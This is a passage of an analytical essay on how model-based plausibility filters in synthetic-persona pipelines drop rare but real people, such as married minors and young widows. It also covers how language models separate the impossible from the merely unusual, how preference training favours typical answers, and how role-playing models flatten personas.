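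*P-ContextBench* (2026), a test of personalised AI assistants, shows how the effects of filters can accumulate. It takes its starting profiles from NVIDIA's American set and expands each through an invented life-story interview of more than 100 questions. A language model then audits the resulting facts for demographic plausibility, behavioural consistency, psychological coherence and political consistency. If NVIDIA's validators remove some kind of person, this later audit cannot restore them. Political consistency could also be a demanding standard, since many real voters hold views that don't fit together neatly.

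Other pipelines begin with what real people have written online, so everyone they drop is a real person. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise bloggers from their posts. A second model scored each summary from 1 to 10 on faithfulness to the posts, coverage, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. They kept a summary only if it scored above 8 overall and above 7 on every other measure, which removed about 30%. Although this filter judges the summary rather than the person, it would still remove unusual bloggers more often if the first model summarised them less accurately. We can't tell from the removal rate whether it does.

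In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) excluded social media users with what they call atypical posting behaviour, meaning fewer than 100 or more than 1,000 posts in two years. The model tended to make things up when a user had too few posts, and it couldn't read them all at once when a user had too many. The rule removes the people who post least and most, although no model judged whether they were plausible.

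Developers can also ask for unusual details when their test depends on them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tests whether AI agents leak private information about their users. It gives each persona about 83 attributes with "rare but plausible" values, to which a language model would assign low probability. If an agent reveals such a value, the value probably came from the persona's data and not from a guess based on general knowledge. The prompts ask for realistic combinations of these rare values, though, so the personas aren't quite a collection of people with rare combinations.

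### What totals and histograms hide

The main pipelines in this section compare as follows.

| Pipeline | Source of the combinations | Who judges, and how | What happens to a reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | Census microdata, with other traits added | GPT-4: consistent or not | A new draw replaces it |
| Liao and colleagues | Every combination of selected values | GPT-4o: 1 or 0 | Deleted |
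| Xiao and colleagues | Random draws over 26 attributes | Human annotators: keep or exclude | Deleted |
| Inoshita and Harada | Random draws weighted by real statistics | A whitelist limits the draws, then a model gives one of three labels | Dropped if implausible |
| Sharma and colleagues | Random assignment to match a clinic study | Fixed rules, set after a model's review | Banned, or limited to a set number |
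| Kapenekakis and colleagues | A statistical model of real records | A model, while it writes the record | Adjusted to look realistic |

Deleting rejected personas leads to the same mix of people as replacing them, because each replacement has to pass the same filter. A set with the planned number of personas can therefore have lost as many unusual people as one that is obviously short.

Developers often check the result by comparing histograms, charts that show how many personas have each value of one attribute. *PERSONA* compares its histograms with the census and reports that the two "correlate strongly if not perfectly". This comparison can reveal too many men or too few pensioners, but it can't detect the loss of a combination of attributes. Suppose a filter removes all the young widows from a set of 1,000 personas, and the developer then restores the original totals for age and marital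 status without adding any young widows back. The histograms will match the originals even though the young widows are still missing.

| | Married | Widowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, before | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Old, before | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| Young, after | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Old, after | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Both versions have 500 young people, 500 old people, 800 married people and 200 widowed people, so their histograms for age and marital status are identical, but the second version has no young widows. The rules of Sharma and colleagues work similarly. They fix the total for each attribute and limit how many teenagers can have several births, so the remaining births must go to older personas.

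*Amalgam*'s results show the same weakness in a real system, though testing single columns alone would not have revealed it. On a single-column test, its records matched the real data about as well as the older statistical method's did, scoring 91% against 92%. On a test of how pairs of columns vary together, where 1 is a perfect match, *Amalgam* scored 0.40 and the older method 0.60. Kapenekakis and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the limited statistics that the language model received, so it doesn't measure the effect of the realism adjustments.

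Comparing pairs of attributes would catch the missing young widows. *PERSONA*'s 33 attributes make 528 pairs, which a program can easily compare, though doing so by hand would be tedious. Pairs can still miss a loss that involves three attributes, such as young widows who work in construction, and tables with more attributes soon become too sparse to compare.

Publishing what the filter removed, group by group, is simpler. Sharma and colleagues reported a different kind of loss this way. One of the models they tested, a small version of Meta's Llama, refused to answer the questionnaire for some personas, sometimes because the persona was a minor. It refused at least once for 17% of all personas, including 60% of those aged 15 to 18 and 7% of those aged 19 to 24. The rate was 61% for personas who hadn't finished high school and 4% for those with some college education. A developer could tabulate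 a plausibility filter's decisions in the same way, using the candidates' attributes and the model's answers, which the developer already has.

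## Rejected combinations that real people have

Developers rarely publish the profiles that their filters reject, but some developers' prompts and rules include examples of what to reject. Anyone can check these examples against marriage certificates, birth certificates and population surveys. Some describe people who can't exist, but others match real people counted in official records.

### Married children

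Liao and colleagues' filter prompt gives a married school-age child as an example of a persona to reject, but many such children exist. UNICEF used data from 82 countries to estimate that 115 million boys and men had married before 18, 23 million of them before 15, according to UN News' *Around 23 million boys have married before reaching 15* (2019). The estimate for marriage before 18 rose to 765 million when girls and women were included. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that in 20 of the 121 countries with data, at least one woman in ten had married by 15.

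UNICEF counts informal unions, in which a child lives with a partner as if married, as child marriage (*Child marriage is a violation of human rights*). Liao and colleagues have a separate label, "cohabiting", for such unions. They also list "school age" and "adolescent" as separate age groups, so the prompt's example probably covers a married 12-year-old but may not cover a married 17-year-old.

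The rate of child marriage varies by country. In West and Central Africa, nearly 40% of young women married before 18, compared with 21% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The 23 attributes that Liao and colleagues used do not include country, so GPT-4o had no information about where a married child lived when it assessed whether such a person could exist.

The United States has two main counts of married minors, and they disagree. One comes from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. UCLA researchers led by Alissa Koski used its 2010–2014 data to estimate that about 78,400 children were or had been married, according to Newswise's *Child marriage occurs in the US*. Nearly a quarter of them had already separated or divorced, and the prompt rejects divorced children too. The Pew Research Center used the same survey to count minors who were still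 married in 2014 and found 57,800 aged 15 to 17 (31,644 girls and 26,156 boys).

The other count comes from marriage certificates and is much lower. *United States' Child Marriage Problem* (2025) estimates that nearly 315,000 minors married between 2000 and 2021. The yearly total fell from 12,829 in 2010 to 6,881 in 2014. The campaign group Unchained At Last asked every state for its records, and researchers at McGill University led the analysis and estimated the missing data.

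From 2012 to 2014, 24,896 minors married. Even if all of them were still under 18 and married at the time of the 2014 survey, they would make up less than half of Pew's 57,800 married minors. The gap is much wider for boys. Girls were 86% of the minors on the certificates, so about 3,500 boys married in those three years, but the survey has 26,156 married boys.

Some of the gap must come from informal unions and from marriages that took place abroad. Errors could explain much of the rest. The United States had about 12.6 million people aged 15 to 17, so if the survey wrongly recorded one in 400 of them as married, it would add about 31,500 people to the estimate. Such errors would affect boys and girls about equally, which fits the survey's nearly even split. Attributing the gap to errors is an inference, since nobody has traced the individual records. Pew Research Center staff worried that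 some families hide a minor's marriage, which would make the estimate too low.

A filter that deleted every married 16-year-old from the survey might remove more erroneous records than real ones. It would still remove 16-year-olds who really are married, because their records look the same as the errors in the age and marital status columns.

The certificates also cover children under 15. Where states gave exact ages, Unchained At Last counted 1,158 fourteen-year-olds, 75 thirteen-year-olds and 43 children aged 10 to 12. These numbers are approximate, because the study's percentages by age don't match its counts. The youngest ages may also include errors, because the list has 17 ten-year-olds but only five eleven-year-olds, while the counts otherwise fall with each younger age.

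Other problems make the count too low. Ohio deleted most years of its data on children who married before 15, and Tennessee withheld every combination of ages with fewer than ten people. Because states can remove the rarest cases, a case's absence from official records is weak evidence that no such child exists.

Fafard St-Germain, Kirby and Urquia (2022), in *Reproductive health among married and unmarried mothers*, used birth certificates and found 11,165 births to married mothers under 18 in the United States from 2014 to 2019, including 363 to mothers under 16. New York presumed that some mothers were married without asking them, so a few of these mothers may not have been married. The count also excludes California births from 2017 to 2019, because those records don't give marital status.

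Human reviewers might not catch the mistake in the prompt. In *What does the American public know about child marriage?*, Lawson, Lynes and colleagues (2020) surveyed Americans online and found that most believed child marriage was illegal throughout the country. At the time, only four of the 50 states had banned it; by September 2025, 16 had. The same respondents greatly overestimated how common child marriage is worldwide, so they knew the practice existed.

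### Teenage mothers and early students

Birth records can also be used to check the caps that Sharma and colleagues set for their 35 personas aged 15 to 18. At most two of these personas could have two or more previous births. Without the cap, random assignment would have given about ten of them that history, because 28% of the women in the clinic study the researchers were matching had it.

Such teenagers exist but are very rare. Fafard St-Germain and colleagues studied 314,098 births to mothers under 18, of which 21,120 were to mothers with one previous birth and 1,534 to mothers with two or more. Mothers with at least two previous births account for about 0.5% of births in this age group and 2.6% of births to mothers aged 18 and 19. At those rates, a group of 35 would include, on average, no more than one such teenager. The comparison is rough because Sharma and colleagues were modelling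 women who had had abortions, but it suggests that their cap is generous.

Early college students are harder to count because statisticians have already run a plausibility check on the records. The records include 2,047 births to mothers under 18 who had some education beyond high school. But Fafard St-Germain and colleagues changed a mother's education to "not available" if it was too high for her age, following a check that the US Division of Vital Statistics used in its 2018 and 2019 files. The education level is missing for 3,788 births to minors, either because it failed the check or because it was left blank, so we can't tell how many of these mothers were early�students and how many had ticked the wrong box.

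The 2,047 births still show that a 17-year-old can have some college education. They can't be used to test Sharma and colleagues' rule against college degrees, because the category "above high school" includes everything from a few college courses to a doctorate.

### Combinations that can't occur

Other examples of impossible people really are impossible. Some are contradictions by definition, because two columns record the same fact in different ways, and a developer can delete those rows without consulting a census. For example, *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) found that one generator of synthetic tables listed 4.5% of its people as both "never married" and "husband".

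Other combinations are impossible because the person is too young to have learned the job. Examples are the five-year-old accountant that Xiao and colleagues removed, the school-age physician in the prompt from Liao and colleagues, and the lawyer in elementary school that Inoshita and Harada exclude. Filters can safely reject these combinations in any country.

A single rule can exclude both impossible and possible people. Sharma and colleagues barred teenage personas from having had an abortion five or more years earlier, which ruled out two answers on the form. The answer "10–49 years" is almost biologically impossible, since even the oldest teenagers would have been eight at most at the time, but "5–9 years" is possible for an 18-year-old. The researchers had drawn an exact age for each persona to run their checks, so they could have allowed the second answer for 18-year-olds and still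 barred it for 15-year-olds.

### Models that judged real tables

Checking the examples tests the developers' assumptions, but testing the models requires giving them real data and counting how much they reject. Slokom and colleagues came close to doing this in a study of privacy. They wanted to know whether an outsider could tell a synthetic table from a real one, which might help them work out which records belong to real people.

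The researchers used two US census datasets. UCI Adult, a well-known machine-learning benchmark, has 30,162 people and readable entries such as "Craft-repair". Their extract from the American Community Survey has 32,561 people and codes categories as numbers. They trained three synthetic-data generators on each dataset, then showed a language model 20 rows at a time from either the real or the synthetic data and asked whether the table was real. In half of the set-ups, the model also received summary statistics for the full dataset. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight one from Google.

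| Model and data | Real tables called real | Synthetic tables called synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, UCI Adult | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, American Community Survey | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini, UCI Adult | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, American Community Survey, table only | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, American Community Survey, with statistics | 100% | 0%, 25% or 100%, depending on the generator |

These results are for matched numbers of trials per model. Over all its UCI Adult verdicts, Llama called 98.3% of the tables real.

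Llama rejected all of the roughly 30 real survey tables it was given. Its reasons included the large number of different values in the category columns and the heavy-tailed incomes (a few people earned far more than the rest). The real data has both features. A filter that judged individuals this way would probably delete the highest earners first, but Llama judged whole tables, and a model's stated reason isn't always what produced its verdict.

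Llama's verdicts may have depended more on the number codes than on the people described. It accepted almost everything when the entries were readable and nothing when they were codes, so it wasn't really distinguishing real tables from synthetic ones in either dataset. It may also have recognised UCI Adult from its training text, since 12% of its verdicts on that dataset mentioned features of the file itself.

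Gemini rejected no real tables. When it labeled a UCI Adult table synthetic, it usually cited one clear contradiction, such as an education level that didn't match its numeric code, rather than unusual people. This suggests that a better model can reject bad data for good reasons. Two human annotators were more accurate than Llama but mostly less accurate than Gemini. Both annotators listed "implausible age and education combinations" among their reasons for calling a table synthetic, and real students who are ahead for their age could fit that description.

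The experiment was small. For UCI Adult, 3,263 of the 3,600 planned calls to the models failed, mainly because of usage limits, which left 337 verdicts, only 50 of them from Gemini. The survey data produced another 114. Gemini made no errors on the roughly 55 real tables it was given, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. Both models are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

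A model's verdict on a 20-row table also doesn't show how it would classify one person. Suppose a model classified 5% of real people as implausible and rejected any table that contained one of them. It would then reject 64% of real 20-row tables (1 − 0.95²⁰). Gemini clearly wasn't doing that, but it could have detected an odd row and still accepted the table because the other 19 looked normal. A persona filter assesses one person at a time, with no normal rows to offset an odd one.

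The models' average reported confidence was 82% to 99% whether their verdicts were right or wrong, so a developer who sent only the low-confidence verdicts to a human would have missed most of the errors.

### Tests on individual records

Kapenekakis and colleagues had a model score real records one at a time. Some were households from a US spending survey, which the model judged in the role of a tax accountant. The text gives no separate average for these households. The overall average was 4.4 out of 5, so the households' average could be as low as 2.6 if the other three datasets all had perfect scores. The abstract gives a higher overall average, and if that figure is right, the lowest possible average for the households is 3.8.

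They reported that many of the synthetic households looked unrealistic, and they suspected the cause was the data's product codes, which mean little to a reader. Real households have the same codes, so the model may have scored some of them lower because of how the file was written, as Llama may have done with the survey tables.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues used the model that agreed best with human annotators to look for contradictions in personas, including some written by people. But the human-written personas were also fictional, so flagging one doesn't count as wrongly rejecting a real person. Inoshita and Harada compared their system's messages with real ones, but they didn't test their persona filter on real people.

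None of these studies ran a persona filter on individual real records and reported how many it rejected in each group, so they provide no measured false rejection rate for any persona filter described here. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

Liao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reject married school-age children, and some real children fit that description. If GPT-4o followed the instruction exactly, its false rejection rate for them was 100%, and a more capable model that followed it just as closely would do no better. The rate for combinations the prompt doesn't mention, such as a young widow, is unknown.

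GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the census-based profiles in *PERSONA*. If those profiles were intact census records, the filter's overall false rejection rate was at most about 9%, even if nearly every rejected profile was genuine. The rate for a small group could be much higher, because a filter can remove the whole group while its overall rejection rate stays low.

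## How language models judge what is possible and what is typical

A filter prompt can't list every combination of attributes. Liao and colleagues told GPT-4o what to do with a married schoolchild, but for a young widow or a retired 30-year-old the model had to rely on its training. These filters have no measured false rejection rate, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on how models treat unusual and impossible events.

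### What a sentence's probability measures

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sentence:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words, and each factor is the chance of a word given the words before it. The product estimates how likely this exact sentence is to appear in text like the training data. It depends on how common the words are, how well they go together and how often people write about such events. None of these is the same as how often the events happen or whether they are possible.

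Rare events aren't always rare in text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) notes that how often events are reported is a poor guide to how often they happen, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the internet overrepresents unlikely events and is full of fiction. Newspapers write about ten-year-olds who go to university, so a model's training data probably includes many of them, but hardly anyone writes about a 52-year-old saleswoman who cycles to work after the rush hour. If a model does confuse the unusual with the impossible, people with dull but rare combinations of traits may be at more risk of being filtered out than people with newsworthy ones.

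### Impossible, unlikely and unrelated

Kauf and colleagues tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. In 128 pairs, the new order usually described something impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it described something unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy". A model was right if it gave the original sentence the higher probability.

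The models were right on 93% to 98% of the pairs with an impossible sentence, but only 74% to 84% of those with an unlikely one. Human ratings were right on 100% and 95% respectively, though the 100% is partly due to the researchers excluding participants who didn't distinguish the impossible sentences from the ordinary ones. Larger models did better on the pairs with an unlikely sentence, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), didn't match people.

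A high score on the unlikely pairs shows that the model gives a boy teaching a nanny a lower probability than a nanny teaching a boy, which is a judgement of typicality. The boy may well exist, for instance if he helps a nanny from abroad with her English. Even the question put to the human raters mixed possibility with typicality, since it defined "plausible" as likely to occur in the real world. A plausibility filter has to tell unlikely events from impossible ones, and a high score doesn't show that a model can do this, because none of these pairs compares an unlikely event with an impossible one.

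Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, built pairs that did. They also separated typicality from relatedness, meaning how closely a word's meaning is connected to the rest of the sentence. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five possible endings:

- "doctor" is possible, typical and related.
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
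- "guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- "medication" is impossible but related.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

Each English comparison used 154 pairs of this kind. The model was right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Range over 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
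| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model did worse than guessing. They usually gave a higher probability to an impossible sentence whose words belong together than to a possible one whose words don't. A smaller test in Mandarin gave similar results, with scores between 22% and 50%.

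Larger models weren't reliably better at this comparison. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 17%, the lowest of all, while the older and slightly smaller Gemma 7B scored 41%. Michaelov and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of models throughout training. The largest improved on the easier comparisons, but its score on the hardest one fell from 37% early in training to 29% at the end. It had learned from more text which words tend to appear together, and those associations were misleading in these sentences.

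A language model can assign a low probability to a description of a possible person and a higher one to an impossible record. A young widow could operate a crane, but few texts mention widowhood, youth and cranes together. Slokom and colleagues' synthetic table included people who were both "never married" and "husband", which is impossible, but the two phrases often appear near each other. A filter that simply removed low-probability descriptions might therefore delete the widow and keep the contradictory records.

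That extrapolates from sentences about events to descriptions of people. Michaelov and colleagues tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. They also found that word frequency affected the scores, so some of the failures may have occurred because "guest" or its equivalent is a rarer word in that position.

### What models represent internally

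A model can contain information that isn't apparent from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Lepori and colleagues looked for the difference between the improbable and the impossible in models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which a model converts text as it processes a sentence.

The researchers used sets of sentences that differed in one detail. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with "yesterday" is inconceivable because the sentence makes no sense. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the model's representation of a sentence in one category from its representation of the matching sentence in the other, then averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a direction in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair of sentences, they measured how far each one lay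 along that direction and compared the two.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probabilities on every pair of categories tested. It also worked on pairs from the same source as Michaelov and colleagues' hardest English comparison, where sentence probabilities were systematically misleading. Results for smaller models were mixed. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear, both as models grew and as training went on, which suggests it is the hardest to learn.

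Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted one statistical model using Gemma 2 9B's positions along three such directions and another using its sentence probabilities.

| Someone is about to… | People who said possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
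| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The internal directions separate five hours from five years, while the sentence probabilities barely do. This is good evidence that models can tell the unusual from the impossible. It doesn't show that they are right about unusual cases, because they were measured against human opinion. Almost half the participants thought that nobody could stay awake for five days, yet a Californian teenager stayed awake for 11 days in 1964. A filter that agreed perfectly with these participants would have had about an even chance of rejecting him.

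The researchers also had to find the directions using labelled examples and access to the model's internals. A developer who sends a persona to GPT-4o gets only the answer, which may not use everything the model represents. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) links representations to answers more closely, because the model in that study also had to classify the sentences. Information about whether a sentence was coherent appeared inside the model before it answered and predicted its answer. Sentence length and word choice explained almost none of this. The author still does not call it a concept of impossibility. Such a model may judge what is possible only by whether it fits patterns learned from language, which would make the model unreliable about people whom that language rarely describes.

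### Typicality bias in preference training

The models that developers use as filters have usually had preference training too, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, and that training amplifies this. They call it typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

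Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r_true is how good the answer really is. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave the answer before preference training, used here to measure how typical the text is. The number α sets how much typicality counts, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

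To estimate α, they used a dataset in which raters had scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. It tended to, and they estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two models they used to measure typicality. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its typicality relative to the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

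Some of this may not be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The effect was smaller in a cruder check on four preference datasets. Five models without preference training gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

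Preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under the formula above is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If there is no typicality bias, γ is 1 and training changes the original probabilities only according to how good each answer is. Typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, so training also raises those probabilities to the power γ, which makes large ones larger relative to small ones.

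For example, a developer asks for the age of an invented widow, and any adult age is an equally good answer. The original model gives an age over 60 in 90% of cases, 25 to 60 in 9% and under 25 in 1%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so the probabilities are squared and then rescaled to add up to 100%. The share of widows over 60 rises to 99%, and the share under 25 falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,200. The true size of γ is hard to know because the value of 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues measured for α can't simply be put into the formula. They used the average log-probability per word or part of a word, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

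Their experiments tracked the diversity of answers from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, through its training. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the model's answers to the same request. The score fell from 22.5% before post-training to 5.3% after preference training. Some of that loss came from the stage in between, when the model learned from example answers, so typicality bias can't account for all of it.

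As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers and their probabilities instead of one answer. This brought the trained model's diversity back up to about 15%. When GPT-4.1 was asked to name a US state, the method brought its answers much closer to how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web pages. For personas, this would be only a partial fix, because it would restore the proportions of people in text, not in the population.

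Later work qualifies both the remedy and the diagnosis. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for probabilities produced about as much variety as asking for many answers. With GPT-4o and up to 1,000 answers, the two methods' coverage differed by less than two percentage points. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' output can also be more varied than the data it should match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. It separately notes that preference training has been shown to reduce variety, and that collecting more preferences doesn't remove the effect.

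Typicality bias gives a good reason to expect that a model inventing personas will produce too few unusual people, but a weaker reason to expect that a model judging personas will reject them. The formula concerns how typical the answer is, and when the question is whether a young widow could exist, neither "yes" nor "no" is obviously the more typical answer. The r_true term should also favour the correct answer if the raters knew the facts. The risk seems greater when a developer asks for a quality or realism score, because a model trained on these preferences may score familiar-sounding profiles higher.

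### From probabilities to verdicts

Kauf and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues left out models trained to answer questions because they wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone. A plausibility filter uses a different probability. When GPT-4o returns a 1 or a 0 for a persona, the answer depends on how probable each digit is after the prompt and the description, not on how probable the description is. GPT-4o can therefore give a 1 a high probability even when the description is very improbable.

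The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, as it did for Liao and colleagues, and use relevant facts such as the legal age of marriage. A current model that does this would almost certainly answer that a guest could discover a cure and a medication could not, so the 31% in the table is not an estimate of how often a filter makes a mistake. Gemini's acceptance of Slokom and colleagues' real census tables is also some evidence that capable models can recognise real data as plausible.

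Reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer from the description alone, as it can for a husband listed as never married. Whether any 13-year-old in the United States is married is a question of fact, and a model that doesn't know the figures has to judge by what seems normal. An instruction to accept rare cases should help because it tells the model what to do when it is unsure. Measuring how much it helps would require testing the same model on the same real people, with and without the instruction.

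The model also has to interpret the instruction as the developer intended. Liao and colleagues' prompt leaves GPT-4o to decide where to draw the line between uncommon and almost impossible. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a way to check whether the meanings match, in which models convert words such as "unlikely" into whole numbers from 0 to 100 and convert random numbers into words.

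That scale would work poorly in a filter. According to the Pew Research Center, about 0.46% of Americans aged 15 to 17 were married in 2014. The nearest whole number is 0, which the scale defines as something that will definitely not happen. A model that correctly rounded the exact figure would still rate marriage at that age as impossible, even though tens of thousands of real teenagers were married.

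People make another mistake that could matter here, which is to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a description. Psychologists call this fit representativeness. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

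A filter that worked this way would treat the same person differently depending on how much detail the description includes. "Widow, 24, crane operator" might fail, while a version that adds a husband killed on the building site where they both worked might pass, although the second describes fewer people. The filter would then be more likely to reject bare lists of labels, like those in *CompanionSafe*, than personas with a life story. A developer can test for this by submitting both versions. If the filter accepts the longer one and rejects the shorter, at least one decision is wrong, because anyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter.

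## How language models portray unusual people

A persona that passes a plausibility filter can still become more ordinary when a language model answers questions or holds a conversation as that persona. For example, the filter for *CompanionSafe* might keep a young widow, but the model that plays her might make her talk like a typical widow or a typical young woman. The benchmark would then still list her attributes but no longer test how a chatbot treats someone like her, and counting the personas that passed the filter wouldn't reveal this.

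### Flattening, stereotyping and exaggeration

Flattening means that simulated people vary less than real ones. Stereotyping means that group membership predicts a persona's answers better than it predicts a real person's. Exaggeration means that the model overstates a characteristic, for instance by making two groups disagree more than they really do.

These faults can occur together or separately. Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 1 to 7. The share of the variation in ratings that group membership explains is

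R² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + s²)

where d is the gap between the two groups' averages and s is the standard deviation within each group, a measure of how far members typically are from their own group's average.

| Population | Group averages | Spread within groups (s) | Explained by group (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Flattened within groups | 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
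| Exaggerated gap | 2.5 and 5.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Everyone near the middle | 4 and 4 | 0.5 | 0% |

The second and third populations are equally stereotyped, one because its members are too alike and the other because its groups are too far apart. The last is very flat but has no stereotyping. All of these faults remove unusual people. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 5% of the real first group rates the policy 6 or higher, compared with about 1% when the gap is exaggerated and almost none in the two flattened populations.

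### How much of human personality models cover

After screening their random profiles, Xiao and colleagues gave the remaining 1,144 personas to eight models. Each model answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers used the answers of 2,058 Americans. One person's 44 ratings form a point in a 44-dimensional space, so the researchers could measure how much of the human region the personas reached:

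Coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[dist(xⱼ, G) ≤ r_k(xⱼ)]

Here N is the number of real people, xⱼ is the j-th person's answers, and G is the set of all the personas' answers. dist(xⱼ, G) is the distance from that person to the nearest persona, and r_k(xⱼ) is the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour among the real people. A person counts as covered if some persona is at least as close as that neighbour. Unusual people are easier to cover by this measure because their human neighbours are further away, so a persona can differ a good deal from an unusual person and still count.

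The last column of the table is Cohen's d, the difference in average score between personas assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low level, divided by the spread within those groups.

| Model | Type | Coverage | High–low gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | General | 0.80 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 0.64 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | Role-play | 0.56 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.47 | 7.8 |
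| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General | 0.44 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | Role-play | 0.38 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | Role-play | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | Role-play | 0.06 | 1.1 |

CoSER-Llama-8B clearly shows flattening. It answered "3" to 84% of the statements and never used "2" or "4". MiniMax-M2-Her had even lower coverage for a different reason. Its answers were more varied than people's, but they had little to do with the traits it was supposed to portray, and most of its personas fell outside the human region. A population of personas can therefore look diverse even when very few of them resemble real people.

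The personas may explain part of the missing coverage, since they came from several countries and had only three levels for each personality trait. As a partial check, Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 Americans. The model's answers still formed separate clusters, while the people's own answers were spread evenly.

When the researchers increased the sample size from 50 to 1,100, coverage rose quickly for real people but slowly for personas. More varied profiles, which *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to produce by rewarding coverage instead of average users, could still lose much of their variety when a model plays them.

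Training a model to play characters lowered its coverage in both cases tested. Further training on characters from literature, which turned Llama 3.1 8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. Typicality bias from ordinary preference training may also lower coverage, but every model in the experiment had already been through post-training, so the results can't show how much.

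The large values of d are evidence of exaggeration. Every model that followed its assigned traits closely had a d above 6. Xiao and colleagues compare this with a d of 2, which personality researchers consider huge. The comparison is a little unfair because that benchmark is for ordinary groups, while these personas were designed to be high or low on the trait. If trait scores follow a bell curve, comparing the top third of real people with the bottom third gives a d of about 4. Qwen3-4B matches that figure, but Qwen3-32B is more than three times as high. A model can get such a result by pushing sociable and unsociable personas to opposite ends of the scale and making the members of each group nearly identical, so exaggeration and flattening occur together here.

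### Details that disappear

Xiao and colleagues also had each persona introduce itself in a few paragraphs, and searched the texts for words that indicated its attributes. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country. Politics appeared in 57%, age in 30% and social class in 23%.

The low rates don't show that the models ignored age and class. Real people don't usually announce their social class to someone they have just met, and the researchers had no human introductions for comparison. A keyword search also misses indirect clues, such as a job or a neighbourhood. But leaving out a person's age matters when it is what makes her unusual. If a model plays a 24-year-old widow and never mentions her age, an LLM judge or a human reader will probably imagine an older woman.

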